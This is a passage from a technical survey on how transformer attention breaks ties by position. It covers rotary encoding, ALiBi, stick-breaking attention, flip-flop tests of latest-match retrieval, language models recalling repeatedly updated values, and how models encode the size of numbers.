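A head can break ties by position only if some part of its score rises or falls steadily across the context. The constructions so far used a coordinate that grows with position for this. Many current language models have no such coordinate and instead use rotary encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. RoPE turns each score into a sum of waves over the distance between query and key. Depending on the waves, the sum can pick out one exact distance or gradually favour nearer or farther tokens.

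### The score as a sum of waves

Rotary encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane, and the encoding rotates that point around the origin by an angle $\omega$ for every position in the text. Take one pair, with the query at position $i$, the key at position $j$ and a distance of $\Delta = i - j$. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write its contribution to the score as

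$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos(\omega\Delta) + (q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)\sin(\omega\Delta)$$

The two positions now appear only through their difference. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency add up to a single shifted wave, so the whole score is

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_m A_m \cos(\omega_m \Delta + \varphi_m)$$

with the division by $\sqrt{d}$ absorbed into the amplitudes. The amplitude $A_m$ is the length of the query's pair times the length of the key's pair. The phase $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the key's pair to the query's before any rotation.

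A model learns the amplitudes and phases through its query and key matrices, and both can differ from token to token. It does not learn the frequencies. Su and colleagues set them in advance to $\omega_m = 10000^{-2m/d}$, with $m$ running from 0 to $d/2 - 1$. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. (*LeRoPE* (2026) describes a variant that learns the frequencies too.)

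Content and position simply add up in a first layer with added position embeddings, but not in a rotary head. A rotary head can score a 3 higher when it comes early and a 9 higher when it comes late, by giving their keys different phases. A term that only breaks ties is harder to build, because it requires a pair of dimensions in which all matching keys have the same entries. A key bias can supply those entries. Key biases cancel in GPT-2's softmax, but rotary encoding turns the bias by a different angle at each position, so it adds a wave to the scores.

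### Fast pairs make a previous-token peak

To attend to the previous token, a head can set every phase to $-\omega_m$. The score becomes $\sum_m A_m \cos(\omega_m(\Delta - 1))$, and all the waves reach their crest together at a distance of 1. Here are the scores for pairs with amplitude 1, first for the fastest pair and then for four pairs with frequencies of 1, 0.56, 0.32 and 0.18:

| Distance | Fastest pair alone | Four pairs together |
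|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.32 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

The fastest pair alone nearly repeats its peak at a distance of 7, and at a distance of 45 it returns to 0.9998 of its peak value. The other three pairs are out of phase with it at a distance of 7, which removes the false peak there. The fast pairs provide most of the sharpness. One token away from the peak, the fastest pair has lost 46% of its amplitude, while the slowest of the four has lost only 1.6%. A score gap of 3 between the previous token and its neighbours requires a modest amplitude of about 4.4 in each of the four pairs.

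In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that a rotary head can put any share of its attention below 100% on the previous token, up to a fixed context length, and that a head with no positional encoding can't, because repeated tokens give it identical keys. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and relies on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions, much as in their construction. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) found similar evidence in Microsoft's Phi-1. Where the fastest pair is strong, the angle between its query and key tends to be about 1 radian, which is how far that pair rotates in one token.

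The same method works for any other fixed distance. *WavePrune* (2026) defines such heads as those in which nearly every position gives nearly all its attention to the token exactly $\Delta$ places back. In Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) found that the queries of these heads lie almost along a single direction whatever the token, and so do the keys. The waves therefore depend very little on content. Removing the fast frequencies weakened the pattern most, and removing the slow ones weakened it least.

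A head of this kind ranks tokens by position rather than by how well they match the query, so it can find the last assignment to x only if that assignment always comes the same number of tokens before the query.

### Slow pairs make a slope

To favour the latest match at any distance, a wave has to keep falling all the way from the query to the far end of the context. A quarter-turn phase, $\varphi = \pi/2$, does this if the pair is slow enough:

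$$A\cos\left(\omega\Delta + \tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) = -A\sin(\omega\Delta) \approx -A\omega\Delta$$

The approximation holds while $\omega\Delta$ is small, because the sine is then nearly a straight line. In this range, the pair acts as a tie-breaking term with a slope of $A\omega$ per token. With the opposite phase, $-\pi/2$, the score rises with distance and favours the earliest match. The model can switch between the two phases just by reversing the sign of the query's pair.

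For a context of 4,096 tokens, the sine must not pass its turning point before the far end. The pair can therefore rotate at most a quarter of a circle over the whole context, which limits $\omega$ to about 0.00038. A head with 128 dimensions has a pair at 0.00037. Near the query, the scores of neighbouring keys differ by $A\omega$, so a gap of 1 between them needs an amplitude $A$ of about 2,600.

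| Distance | Score with phase $+\pi/2$ | Score with phase $-\pi/2$ | Gap to the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | −998 | 998 | 0.92 |
| 2,048 | −1,844 | 1,844 | 0.71 |
| 3,072 | −2,409 | 2,409 | 0.38 |
| 4,000 | −2,606 | 2,606 | 0.04 |

An amplitude of 2,600 is far larger than the score range of about 78 in the max-of-K models. The match margin would also have to exceed the full range of the slope, which is about 2,600 too. A 128-dimensional head has nine pairs that rotate slowly enough, and it could spread the slope across them, but each would still need an amplitude of about 500.

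A much smaller amplitude is enough when the matches are far apart. If two matches are near the query but 100 tokens from each other, an amplitude of only 26 makes their scores differ by 1. So a rotary head can plausibly prefer a recent paragraph to an old one, but a single slow pair won't separate two adjacent tokens.

The flat end of the slope is a particular problem for finding the earliest match. When the query comes late in the text, the first tokens fall at this end, where neighbouring tokens differ by only 0.04. A phase of $-3\pi/4$ avoids this by making the slope steepest in the middle of the context and keeping 71% of that steepness at both ends. An amplitude of about 3,700 then gives neighbours a gap of at least 1 everywhere. A phase of $\pi/4$ does the same for the latest match.

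Slow pairs also add an unintended positional preference. Suppose a head uses the slowest pair for a content match, with an amplitude of 20 and a phase of 0. A match 100 tokens back scores almost exactly 20. A match 4,000 tokens back scores 17.9, because rotation has turned its key away from the query, so the nearer match gets about eight times the weight. This effect is often smaller in newer models. Meta's Llama 3 replaced the 10,000 in the frequency formula with 500,000, and with that change the match 4,000 tokens back would score only about 0.001 below 20.

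### The dispute over decay

Su and colleagues argued that rotary encoding has the advantage of making scores decay as distance grows, which fits the intuition that distant tokens should have less to do with each other. Their argument groups the terms of the sum to obtain an upper limit on the size of the score. This limit is the product of two factors, one that depends on how much the query-key products differ from pair to pair and one that depends only on distance. A plot shows the second factor falling as distance increases.

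But a score can stay flat or even rise while the limit falls. The limit also applies to the score's absolute value, so a negative score would have to rise towards zero as the limit shrank.

The attention score decays with distance when every query and key pair starts out aligned. If all 64 pairs have amplitude 1 and phase 0, the score at distance 0 is 64. Each tenfold increase in distance takes about 16 more pairs out of step, so the average score falls by about 16. At a distance of 1,000, this average falls by only 0.007 per token, while the fastest pair alone can change the score by almost 1 from one token to the next. The decay therefore favours near regions of the text over far ones, but the score's oscillations determine which of two neighbouring matches scores higher.

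Barbero and colleagues reply that trained queries and keys need not be aligned. They prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key whose score with that query is highest at exactly that distance. They also prove that if the entries of queries and keys are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. Their plots show the score decaying with distance for vectors filled with ones but not for random vectors.

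The first proof establishes that rotary encoding doesn't force scores to decay. The second is less informative about language models, because the queries and keys of a trained head are neither random nor aligned. Barbero and colleagues studied trained heads in Gemma 7B by averaging the lengths of the query and key pairs over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs were by far the longest in every layer. Fast pairs stood out mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, the two heads that used them most were the previous-token head and one in which each token attends to itself.

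Barbero and colleagues conclude that Gemma uses fast pairs for position and slow pairs mostly for meaning, since slow rotation disturbs a content match the least. Pair length is indirect evidence for this, because it limits how much a pair can contribute to a score, but a long pair may add nearly the same amount to every key's score.

Recent papers still repeat the decay claim. *Beyond Real* (2025) lists long-context decay among the properties of rotary encoding. In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, Shen, Yin and colleagues treat decay as desirable and report that it breaks down beyond the training length. They suspect this happens because too many query and key pairs form obtuse angles. In the wave formula, such a pair contributes a negative amount at distance 0, and rotation can then raise it.

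### What slow pairs do after training

Later work confirms part of Barbero and colleagues' account of how fast and slow pairs differ. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) tested how attention changes when the tokens change places. Attention tended to stay at the same positions with faster pairs and to follow the tokens with slower ones.

Wu and colleagues object to treating the slow pairs as purely semantic, because a slow wave still changes with distance, only more gradually, and can order distances over a longer range. They call this range the pair's field. It is $\pi/\omega$, the distance over which a wave with phase 0 falls before it starts to rise again. Slower waves have lower resolution because they change less between neighbours.

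In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small two-layer model on sequences of 4,096 noisy values, divided into blocks with one hidden value each. The model always had to retrieve the value 16 positions back, and only the block length varied, from 32 to 2,048. With longer blocks, the second layer used slower pairs. The average frequency in use was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to their theory's prediction of $\pi$ divided by the block length. The model therefore learned frequencies that suited how far useful information extended, even though the distance to the target never changed.

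This supports the idea that slow pairs help encode position, but not that they do so precisely. In the theory, a frequency is useful if it distinguishes distant tokens from one at distance 0, whereas breaking a tie requires distinguishing two matching tokens from each other.

Jonasson examines one slow pair in Phi-1, which turns by about 2 radians over the model's 2,048-token context. In the head Jonasson studied, the pair's contribution starts at about −35, falls further, then rises again, but never exceeds its starting value within the context. Pairs that start below zero and behave this way have a phase between roughly 90 and 120 degrees, close to the quarter turn that favours recent tokens. Similar pairs appear across the heads of Phi-1 and in Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

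When Jonasson left this pair out, the scores of tokens up to 50 places back all shifted by about the same amount, which barely affects their relative weights after softmax. At longer distances the shift was no longer uniform, and distant tokens where the faster waves lined up again would have drawn attention. So the slow pair suppresses distant tokens but does little to separate near ones. Even with an amplitude of 100, its contribution to the score would change by at most 0.1 from one token to the next, or about 0.01 after the division by $\sqrt{64}$.

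Barbero and colleagues also tested whether models need the slowest pairs to rotate. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with a context of about 8,000 tokens and switched off rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.463 to 4.441. With no rotation in any pair, it was 4.859. The pairs that still rotated all turned by more than about 0.001 radians per token, so no pair's contribution to the score could keep rising or falling with distance for more than about 3,100 tokens. Ordinary text prediction at this length evidently doesn't depend on a contribution that rises or falls steadily across the whole context. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it could hide worse results on the few predictions that require choosing between distant matches.

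Heads that match content seem to depend little on rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much rotation changes each head's query-key matrix, relative to the matrix without rotation. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token, had unusually low values. The ten strongest in each model were in the lowest 30% of all heads, and in one model they were in the lowest 7%. Low values leave induction heads less room for a strong preference for recent copies. They could still have a positional term that breaks ties between copies, since such a term has to be small compared with the match margin.

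Stretching a trained model to longer contexts weakens any slope it has learned. Position interpolation, a common method, divides every frequency by the same factor. Quadrupling the context makes each wave four times longer, so the score difference between neighbouring tokens on a slope shrinks to about a quarter. Wu and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 7B with strings of short arithmetic problems. The model kept some accuracy beyond its normal context of 4,096 tokens but lost accuracy across the whole range of lengths. They attribute the loss to coarser resolution, since each problem still requires exact alignment between digits.

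### ALiBi adds a fixed slope

ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, is much simpler. It leaves queries and keys alone and subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token of distance:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m(i - j)$$

Within a row, $-m(i-j)$ equals $+mj$ up to a constant, so ALiBi adds the tie-breaking slope of the latest-match construction, with $\delta = m$. Of two equally good matches, the later one always scores higher, by $m$ times the distance between them, however far they are from the query.

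Since the slope is preset, a head can only adjust its match margin to compensate. With $m = 0.5$ and 4,096 tokens, that margin must exceed 2,047 for the first token to outscore the last. A head also can't reverse the slope to favour the earliest match.

### Order without positional encoding

The causal mask also introduces order, and across many layers it favours the beginning of the text. Suppose a model has three tokens and every head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. The first token can attend only to itself, while the later ones mix in what came before. After several layers, the vector at the third position draws on the original tokens as follows:

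| Attention layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even when attention is uneven, provided the weights stay bounded. Their model omits the residual connections that let each position in a real transformer keep its own content. They also show that encodings with a distance penalty work against this effect.

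The table describes accumulated influence, not attention scores. Two identical keys still get the same score within any one head, so the mask favours early tokens without scoring one match above another. The mask also makes a later match's contents less distinct, because they already include material from earlier tokens.

A preference for recent tokens can also arise without positional encoding. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies models that alternate between local layers, where each position attends only to a window of recent tokens, and global layers, where it attends to the whole context with no positional encoding. Kimi K3, a large 2026 model, has a similar design but uses a different kind of local layer.

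The effect starts with overlapping windows. If a layer averages the last 64 tokens, its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 inputs, so they are nearly the same vector. Outputs 32 positions apart share half their inputs, and outputs 64 or more apart share none. When the inputs are unrelated to each other, the similarity between two outputs falls in a straight line:

$$\text{similarity}(\Delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\Delta}{w} \quad \text{for } \Delta < w$$

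Here $w$ is the window size. A later layer can use this if its query-key matrix gives higher scores to similar vectors, since nearby keys then score higher. Layers that average over the entire past provide a much weaker signal, because at position 1,000 the averages for two positions ten tokens apart share 99% of their inputs.

Dawes and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters to check this. Before training, the scores in the full-context layers hardly depended on distance, but a preference for near tokens appeared early in training and remained. In models with no positional encoding in any layer, windows that were too large made training collapse.

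These measurements average over all kinds of query and key, so they show a general preference for nearness, but not that the nearer of two equally good matches reliably scores higher. The simple version of the mechanism gives no reason to expect this when both keys are outside the window, more than $w$ tokens back, since they are then equally dissimilar to the query. The preference may reach further in deeper layers.

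A model with only full-context layers might instead break ties with the $1/j$ term, which a head can compute from the causal mask. Dawes and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which probes (simple models trained to read information from activations) could recover a token's absolute position in such models but not in models that also have windowed layers. This result shows that the information is present, but it is still not known whether any head uses it to choose between matches.

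### Stick-breaking builds in the latest match

Stick-breaking attention changes how scores become weights. It first converts each score separately into a fraction between 0 and 1, $\beta_j = 1/(1+e^{-s_j})$. Then it goes backwards from the most recent key. Each key takes its fraction of whatever weight is left, as if breaking pieces off a stick:

$$w_j = \beta_j \prod_{k > j} (1 - \beta_k)$$

The product runs over the keys between $j$ and the query, so a match that takes nearly all of the remaining weight leaves almost none for earlier matches. Suppose matches score 5, so $\beta = 0.993$, and non-matches score −12, so $\beta = 0.000006$. Of two adjacent matches, the later one gets about 149 times the weight of the earlier one. A single match at the start of a 4,096-token context still gets about 97% of the total weight, because each of the 4,095 later non-matches takes very little.

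This requires a match margin of 17. An added slope that gives the same preference between adjacent matches would be about 5 per token and require a margin of more than 20,000. With stick-breaking, the margin has to grow only with the logarithm of the context length to keep the total share taken by non-matches small.

The construction of stick-breaking therefore ranks matches by recency, as long as the content scores clearly separate matches from non-matches. If matches score 0, each takes only half of the remaining weight, so the latest one gets at most half of the total. The weights also don't have to add up to one. With no match among 4,096 tokens, the head in this example assigns only about 2.5% of its attention, whereas a softmax head would have to assign all of it.

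## How reliably trained transformers find the latest match

Stick-breaking attention favors the latest match by design, but a softmax transformer has to learn to do so during training. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably it does this on the very simple task of remembering a single bit.

### Remembering one bit

In their flip-flop language, instructions alternate with bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i tells the model to ignore the next bit, and r asks for the stored bit. Here is a short example:

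`w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1`

The final bit has to be 1 because the latest write stored a 1. The matches are the bits that follow a w, and the attention head has to attend to the last of them.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 tokens in which about 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. They then tested the models on new strings of the same kind and on two kinds that rarely occur in training:

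| Test strings | Share of ignores | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like training | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

They trained 500 copies of their baseline model, which has six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Apart from a few runs that never converged, the models made no errors on strings like those in training. On both sparse and dense strings, the models made sporadic errors at rates that varied widely between random seeds and even between checkpoints of one run.

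An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. With 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training steps, it answered every read correctly in all 100 runs. An LSTM can overwrite the old bit when a new one arrives, while a transformer keeps every earlier write in its context and has to choose among them at each read.

Liu and colleagues tried many remedies, training 10,625 transformers in all. One was attention sharpening, which adds a penalty during training when heads spread their attention over many tokens. It cut errors about tenfold but didn't eliminate them. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far, though only 6 of 25 such runs finished with no detected errors. More training on the original kind of string improved results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones.

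That trade-off resembles the conflict between match margin and positional slope. In a sparse string, the latest write can be hundreds of tokens back, so the margin has to outweigh the slope over a long distance. In a dense string, nearly every second instruction is a write, so the slope has to be steep enough to separate writes that are close together. But a six-layer model can solve the task in other ways, so the resemblance doesn't establish that this conflict causes the trade-off.

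### A slope that changes with the query's position

Models with sharpened attention still make errors, so blurred attention can't be the only problem. Liu and colleagues prove that even a head with hard attention can attend to the wrong token. Their proof covers a single head with linear position encodings, where one coordinate of the embedding grows in proportion to position.

In the four-part expansion of the score, the position-position part then contains the product of the query's position $i$ and the key's position $j$. For a given query token, the slope of the score over key positions is therefore

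$$\delta_i = a + \kappa i$$

Here $a$ comes from the query token, and $\kappa$ from the query and key weights for the position coordinate. The slope changes as the query moves through the text. Liu and colleagues show that the head can be right at every length only if $\kappa$ is exactly zero, which requires the query and key weight vectors for that coordinate to be orthogonal.

If $\kappa$ is positive, the slope keeps steepening. After one write and a long run of ignores, the newest ignore's score grows with the square of the length, while the write's score grows only in proportion to the length, so the ignore eventually scores higher. If $\kappa$ is negative, the slope eventually reverses, and the head attends more to a write at the very start than to one just before the query.

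For example, suppose writes score 100 higher than other tokens, $a = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.0002$. At position 500 the slope is 0.2, so a token can gain at most 99.8 from its position, and the latest write still scores highest. At position 834 the slope is about 0.27, so an ignore 800 positions after the latest write gains about 213 and scores higher than the write. A $\kappa$ this small causes no errors up to length 500, so training on strings of that length would barely penalise it.

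Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure in a one-layer model trained on strings of length 500. On a string of length 834 with two writes, its attention was correct at early positions, then drifted and settled on recent tokens that carried no information. They suspect the position encoding caused this but didn't isolate its effect. Another sharpened model had the opposite problem and kept attending to the first write. They suggest that the causal mask may encourage this, because early tokens are visible to more queries during training.

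### Later work on the flip-flop problem

The limits on expressive power that Jerad and colleagues proved can't fully explain these errors, because Liu and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer with position encodings that solves the task. Its second layer adds a positional term to a match bonus, and its scores have to grow with the string's length.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) changes the encoding instead. Rotary encoding rotates a key by an angle that depends only on distance, while PaTH applies transformations that depend on the tokens between the key and the query. A later write can therefore weaken the match between the query and an earlier write. The paper proves that two PaTH layers can solve the flip-flop task almost perfectly up to any chosen length, with numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with that length. Like the construction by Liu and colleagues, this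 proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

Newer experiments show the same weakness on long inputs. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) describes small two-layer models that see each key twice, with different values, and must return the newer value. With softmax attention and rotary encoding, the models learned to favour the newer value at training lengths of up to 256 tokens, but accuracy fell rapidly on longer inputs with more keys. A build-up of old values can't explain the drop, because each key still had only one, although having more keys also makes it harder to match the right one. Researchers still use the flip-flop task to test new architectures, for example in *Tasklets* (2026), which replaces the bits with digits.

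### Repeated updates in language models

Pretrained language models have to find the latest match whenever a text updates the same value several times. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this on models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They gave the models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: dune", never updating the same key twice in a row. The models then had to report the last value of every key.

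Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per key, as that number rose from 3 to 400. Nearly all mid-sized models went from perfect accuracy to 0%, while the largest declined more slowly. Wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final value when there were few updates, but as updates increased they came from much earlier and eventually included values that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly.

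More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control with a stream of fixed length. They gave each of the 46 keys the same number of updates and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly always when reporting two keys but less than 5% of the time when reporting all 46. The old values competing with each answer were the same in both cases, so a weak positional preference can't by itself explain the drop. Reporting many values at once also seems to make the task harder.

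Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar design but asked for either the first or the last value in the same sequences. With three values per key, average accuracy over 39 models was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the last. They combined each model's results at all lengths into one score, with a maximum of about 188:

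| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the last. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to a bias in attention towards early tokens, but they didn't measure attention. The test's design may also contribute, because the 46 initial values come before the updates, so the first-value answers are grouped together while the last values are scattered among updates to other keys. In 42.5% of last-value errors, the model returned no value at all, which one wouldn't expect if a head were simply attending to the wrong position.

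Larger models did better at last-value recall in Wang and Sun's tests, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship with model size. Their sample has more mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, and they had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models.

### Current models

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, asked about only one variable at a time. In their hardest version, the variable had 256 old values before its current one. They compared this with texts of similar length in which the variable had no old values:

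| Model | Correct with 256 old values | Correct with none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

GPT-5 does much better on this test than on Chattaraj and Raj's, presumably because it has to follow one variable instead of 46. The three successful models generate reasoning text before they answer, which lets them find and check candidates over many steps. Their success therefore doesn't show that any single attention head reliably finds the latest match.

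Even reasoning models often fail when one answer requires many lookups. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, and asked which item a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both were right every time when the prompt listed the final contents. In all its completed answers, Opus traced the slot backwards, repeatedly finding the latest earlier operation that changed the slot it was following. If each lookup were 99% reliable, 100 lookups in a row would all succeed only 37% of the time. But the task also requires keeping track of the moves, so these failures are only weak evidence about the positional term on its own.

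### Retrieval by position and by content

If a text contains "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" followed by the question "What does Tim love?", a model could find the answer by looking for "Tim" or for the fourth statement. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine several such methods.

They used a causal intervention. They ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question of what Ann loves. Then they copied the internal vector at the last token from this run into the run on the first text. The model's new answer indicates what information the vector carried:

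| Retrieval method | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second statement | Jam |
| Lexical | The statement about Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive method is useful for questions like "Who loves pie?". The causal mask prevents the vector at "Ann" from containing the "pie" that comes after it, so the model first has to get a pointer back to "Ann".

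When given 20 statements, Google's Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for the first and last few. In the middle, the positional method explained only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighbouring statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula that combines a broad positional peak with two sharp content-based ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.95 against the model's answer probabilities, compared with 0.44 for a formula that always picked the exact position. The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information nearly vanished for the first half of the statements, except for the first one.

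Position here means a statement's place in the list, not its distance in tokens. Every name appears only once, so the lexical method always finds a single match. If Ann changed her mind four times, the lexical method would match all five statements about her, and the model would need information about order to choose between them. A broad positional peak might easily favour the fourth statement over the fifth.

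Choosing among several values seems to require more than ordinary retrieval. Guo and colleagues ranked heads in Qwen2.5-7B by how well they copy a value that appears once, and again by how much they favour the latest of several values. The two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02), although a few heads scored highly on both.

### Why old values win

When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B returned an old value, the current value was still available in the final layer. Guo and colleagues found this with a probe at the position where the model answers. In these cases, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen and 82% for Llama, compared with at most about 6% when the labels were shuffled. This doesn't show whether the models were using the current value.

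In Pythia-160M, a model small enough to examine head by head, they compared how two important heads choose a token with how they copy it:

| Measurement | Correct answers | Old-value answers |
|---|---|---|
| First head: score lead of the current value | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| First head: attention to the current value | 75% | 40% |
| First head: copying strength | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Second head: score lead of the current value | 1.86 | −6.31 |
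| Second head: attention to the current value | 57% | 8% |
| Second head: copying strength | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the errors, these heads give the strongest old value a higher score than the latest value, while their copying hardly changes, so they fail in the query-key product. The measurements don't separate the positional part of the score from the content part. The pattern may differ between models. In Qwen, old values' share of the attention was 19 percentage points higher in errors than in correct answers, but in Llama the difference was about 1 point and could be due to chance.

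One possible cause is the sheer number of old values. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively suppressing overwritten entries. A large enough score gap would do this, but the required gap grows with the number of entries. If the current value leads each of $k$ old values by $\Delta$, its share of the attention among them is

$$\frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

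With a lead of 1.7, the latest value's share is 85% against one old value, 41% against eight and 2% against 256. Plotted against the logarithm of $k$, the share follows an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, much like Wang and Sun's accuracy curves.

But the model can still answer correctly when the current value gets only a small share of the attention. In the max-of-K models, copies of the runner-up all support the same wrong answer, whereas here the old values differ. Even with a 2% share, the current value gets more attention than any single old one. For the model to answer with an old value, that value has to outscore the current one, or another part of the network has to overturn the current value's small lead. Having more old values makes it more likely that one of them outscores the current value. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, at least one would 8% of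 the time with eight old values and 92% of the time with 256.

The wrong values a model returns can indicate how its positional term behaves. Most errors should be the most recent old value if the slope favours recent tokens but is too weak, and the first value if the slope is reversed. In Guo and colleagues' simplest task, Qwen2.5-7B returned the most recent of eight old values in 44% of its old-value errors, compared with 12.5% for a random choice, and it never returned the first. This suggests a weak preference for recent tokens. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests with three values per key, the errors were instead strongly biased towards the earliest values.

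Rotary encoding could produce either pattern. Guo and colleagues give the example of a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens. When the current value is 1 token back and the old value is 5 tokens back, the current value gets about six times as much attention. If both are 5 tokens farther away, the old value gets six times as much, even though their order is unchanged.

They also tried to predict Qwen's answers by adding two scores read from the model's internal state, one for matching the right variable and one for recency. The sum correctly predicted 43% of the answers, but the matching score alone predicted 79%. Adding the two scores therefore describes the whole model's choices poorly, even if individual heads work that way.

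Other errors occur because the content condition is too loose. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, a user might switch from a visual learning style to reading, then later remark that visual was an earlier choice that no longer applies. The remark mentions the old value without restoring it. When the researchers moved such a remark closer to the question and kept the rest of the dialogue's content the same, Qwen's rate of old-value answers rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no old-value answers in either version. A stronger preference for recent tokens would probably make Qwen's mistake more common, because the latest mention of a learning style is not the latest update.

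Guo and colleagues corrected most old-value errors by raising the current value's attention score in selected heads and lowering the old values' scores by the same amount. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral 7B, while the same change in randomly chosen heads didn't help on average. This confirms that the scores control the answer, but the method needs a separate program to find the latest match first.

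## How pretrained language models represent the size of numbers

A head in a pretrained language model would need a size direction like the one in the max-of-K models to pick out the largest number in a text. Researchers have found such directions in many language models, which also encode the same numbers in several other ways.

### When the whole number becomes available

Before a model runs, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and tokenisers treat numbers differently:

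| Model | Numbers with a token of their own |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 to 361 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 |
| Llama 3 | 0 to 999 |
| Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 | Single digits only |

Models in the last group split 57 into a 5 and a 7, and the 5 has the same embedding as the 5 in 5,000. A first-layer head can therefore use the embeddings to rank digits, but not whole numbers. Because of the causal mask, the last digit is the first position that can hold the whole value. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) takes its measurements at this position in Qwen2.5-7B.

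The earlier digits of a number hold partial values. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, could read the value 123 at the third digit of 12345678. A head that selects numbers by size can therefore select a partial value by mistake. In a text with the numbers 578 and 91, the five digit positions hold 5, 57, 578, 9 and 91. Selecting the largest value still gives 578, but selecting the smallest gives 5, and selecting the next value above 50 gives 57 instead of 91. The model can't mark the last digit as final, because at the 8 in 578 it hasn't yet processed the next token, which could be another digit. A head could avoid the problem by attending to the token after the number, since Zhu and colleagues could still read the value at later positions.

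Llama 3 has the same difficulty with numbers from 1,000 upwards, which it also has to split.

### A linear readout of the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the vector at its last digit. They used the logarithm because the raw values span too wide a range for a stable fit. The probes' $R^2$, the share of the variation that their predictions account for, was high at every layer. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. Probes with a nonlinear layer did no better.

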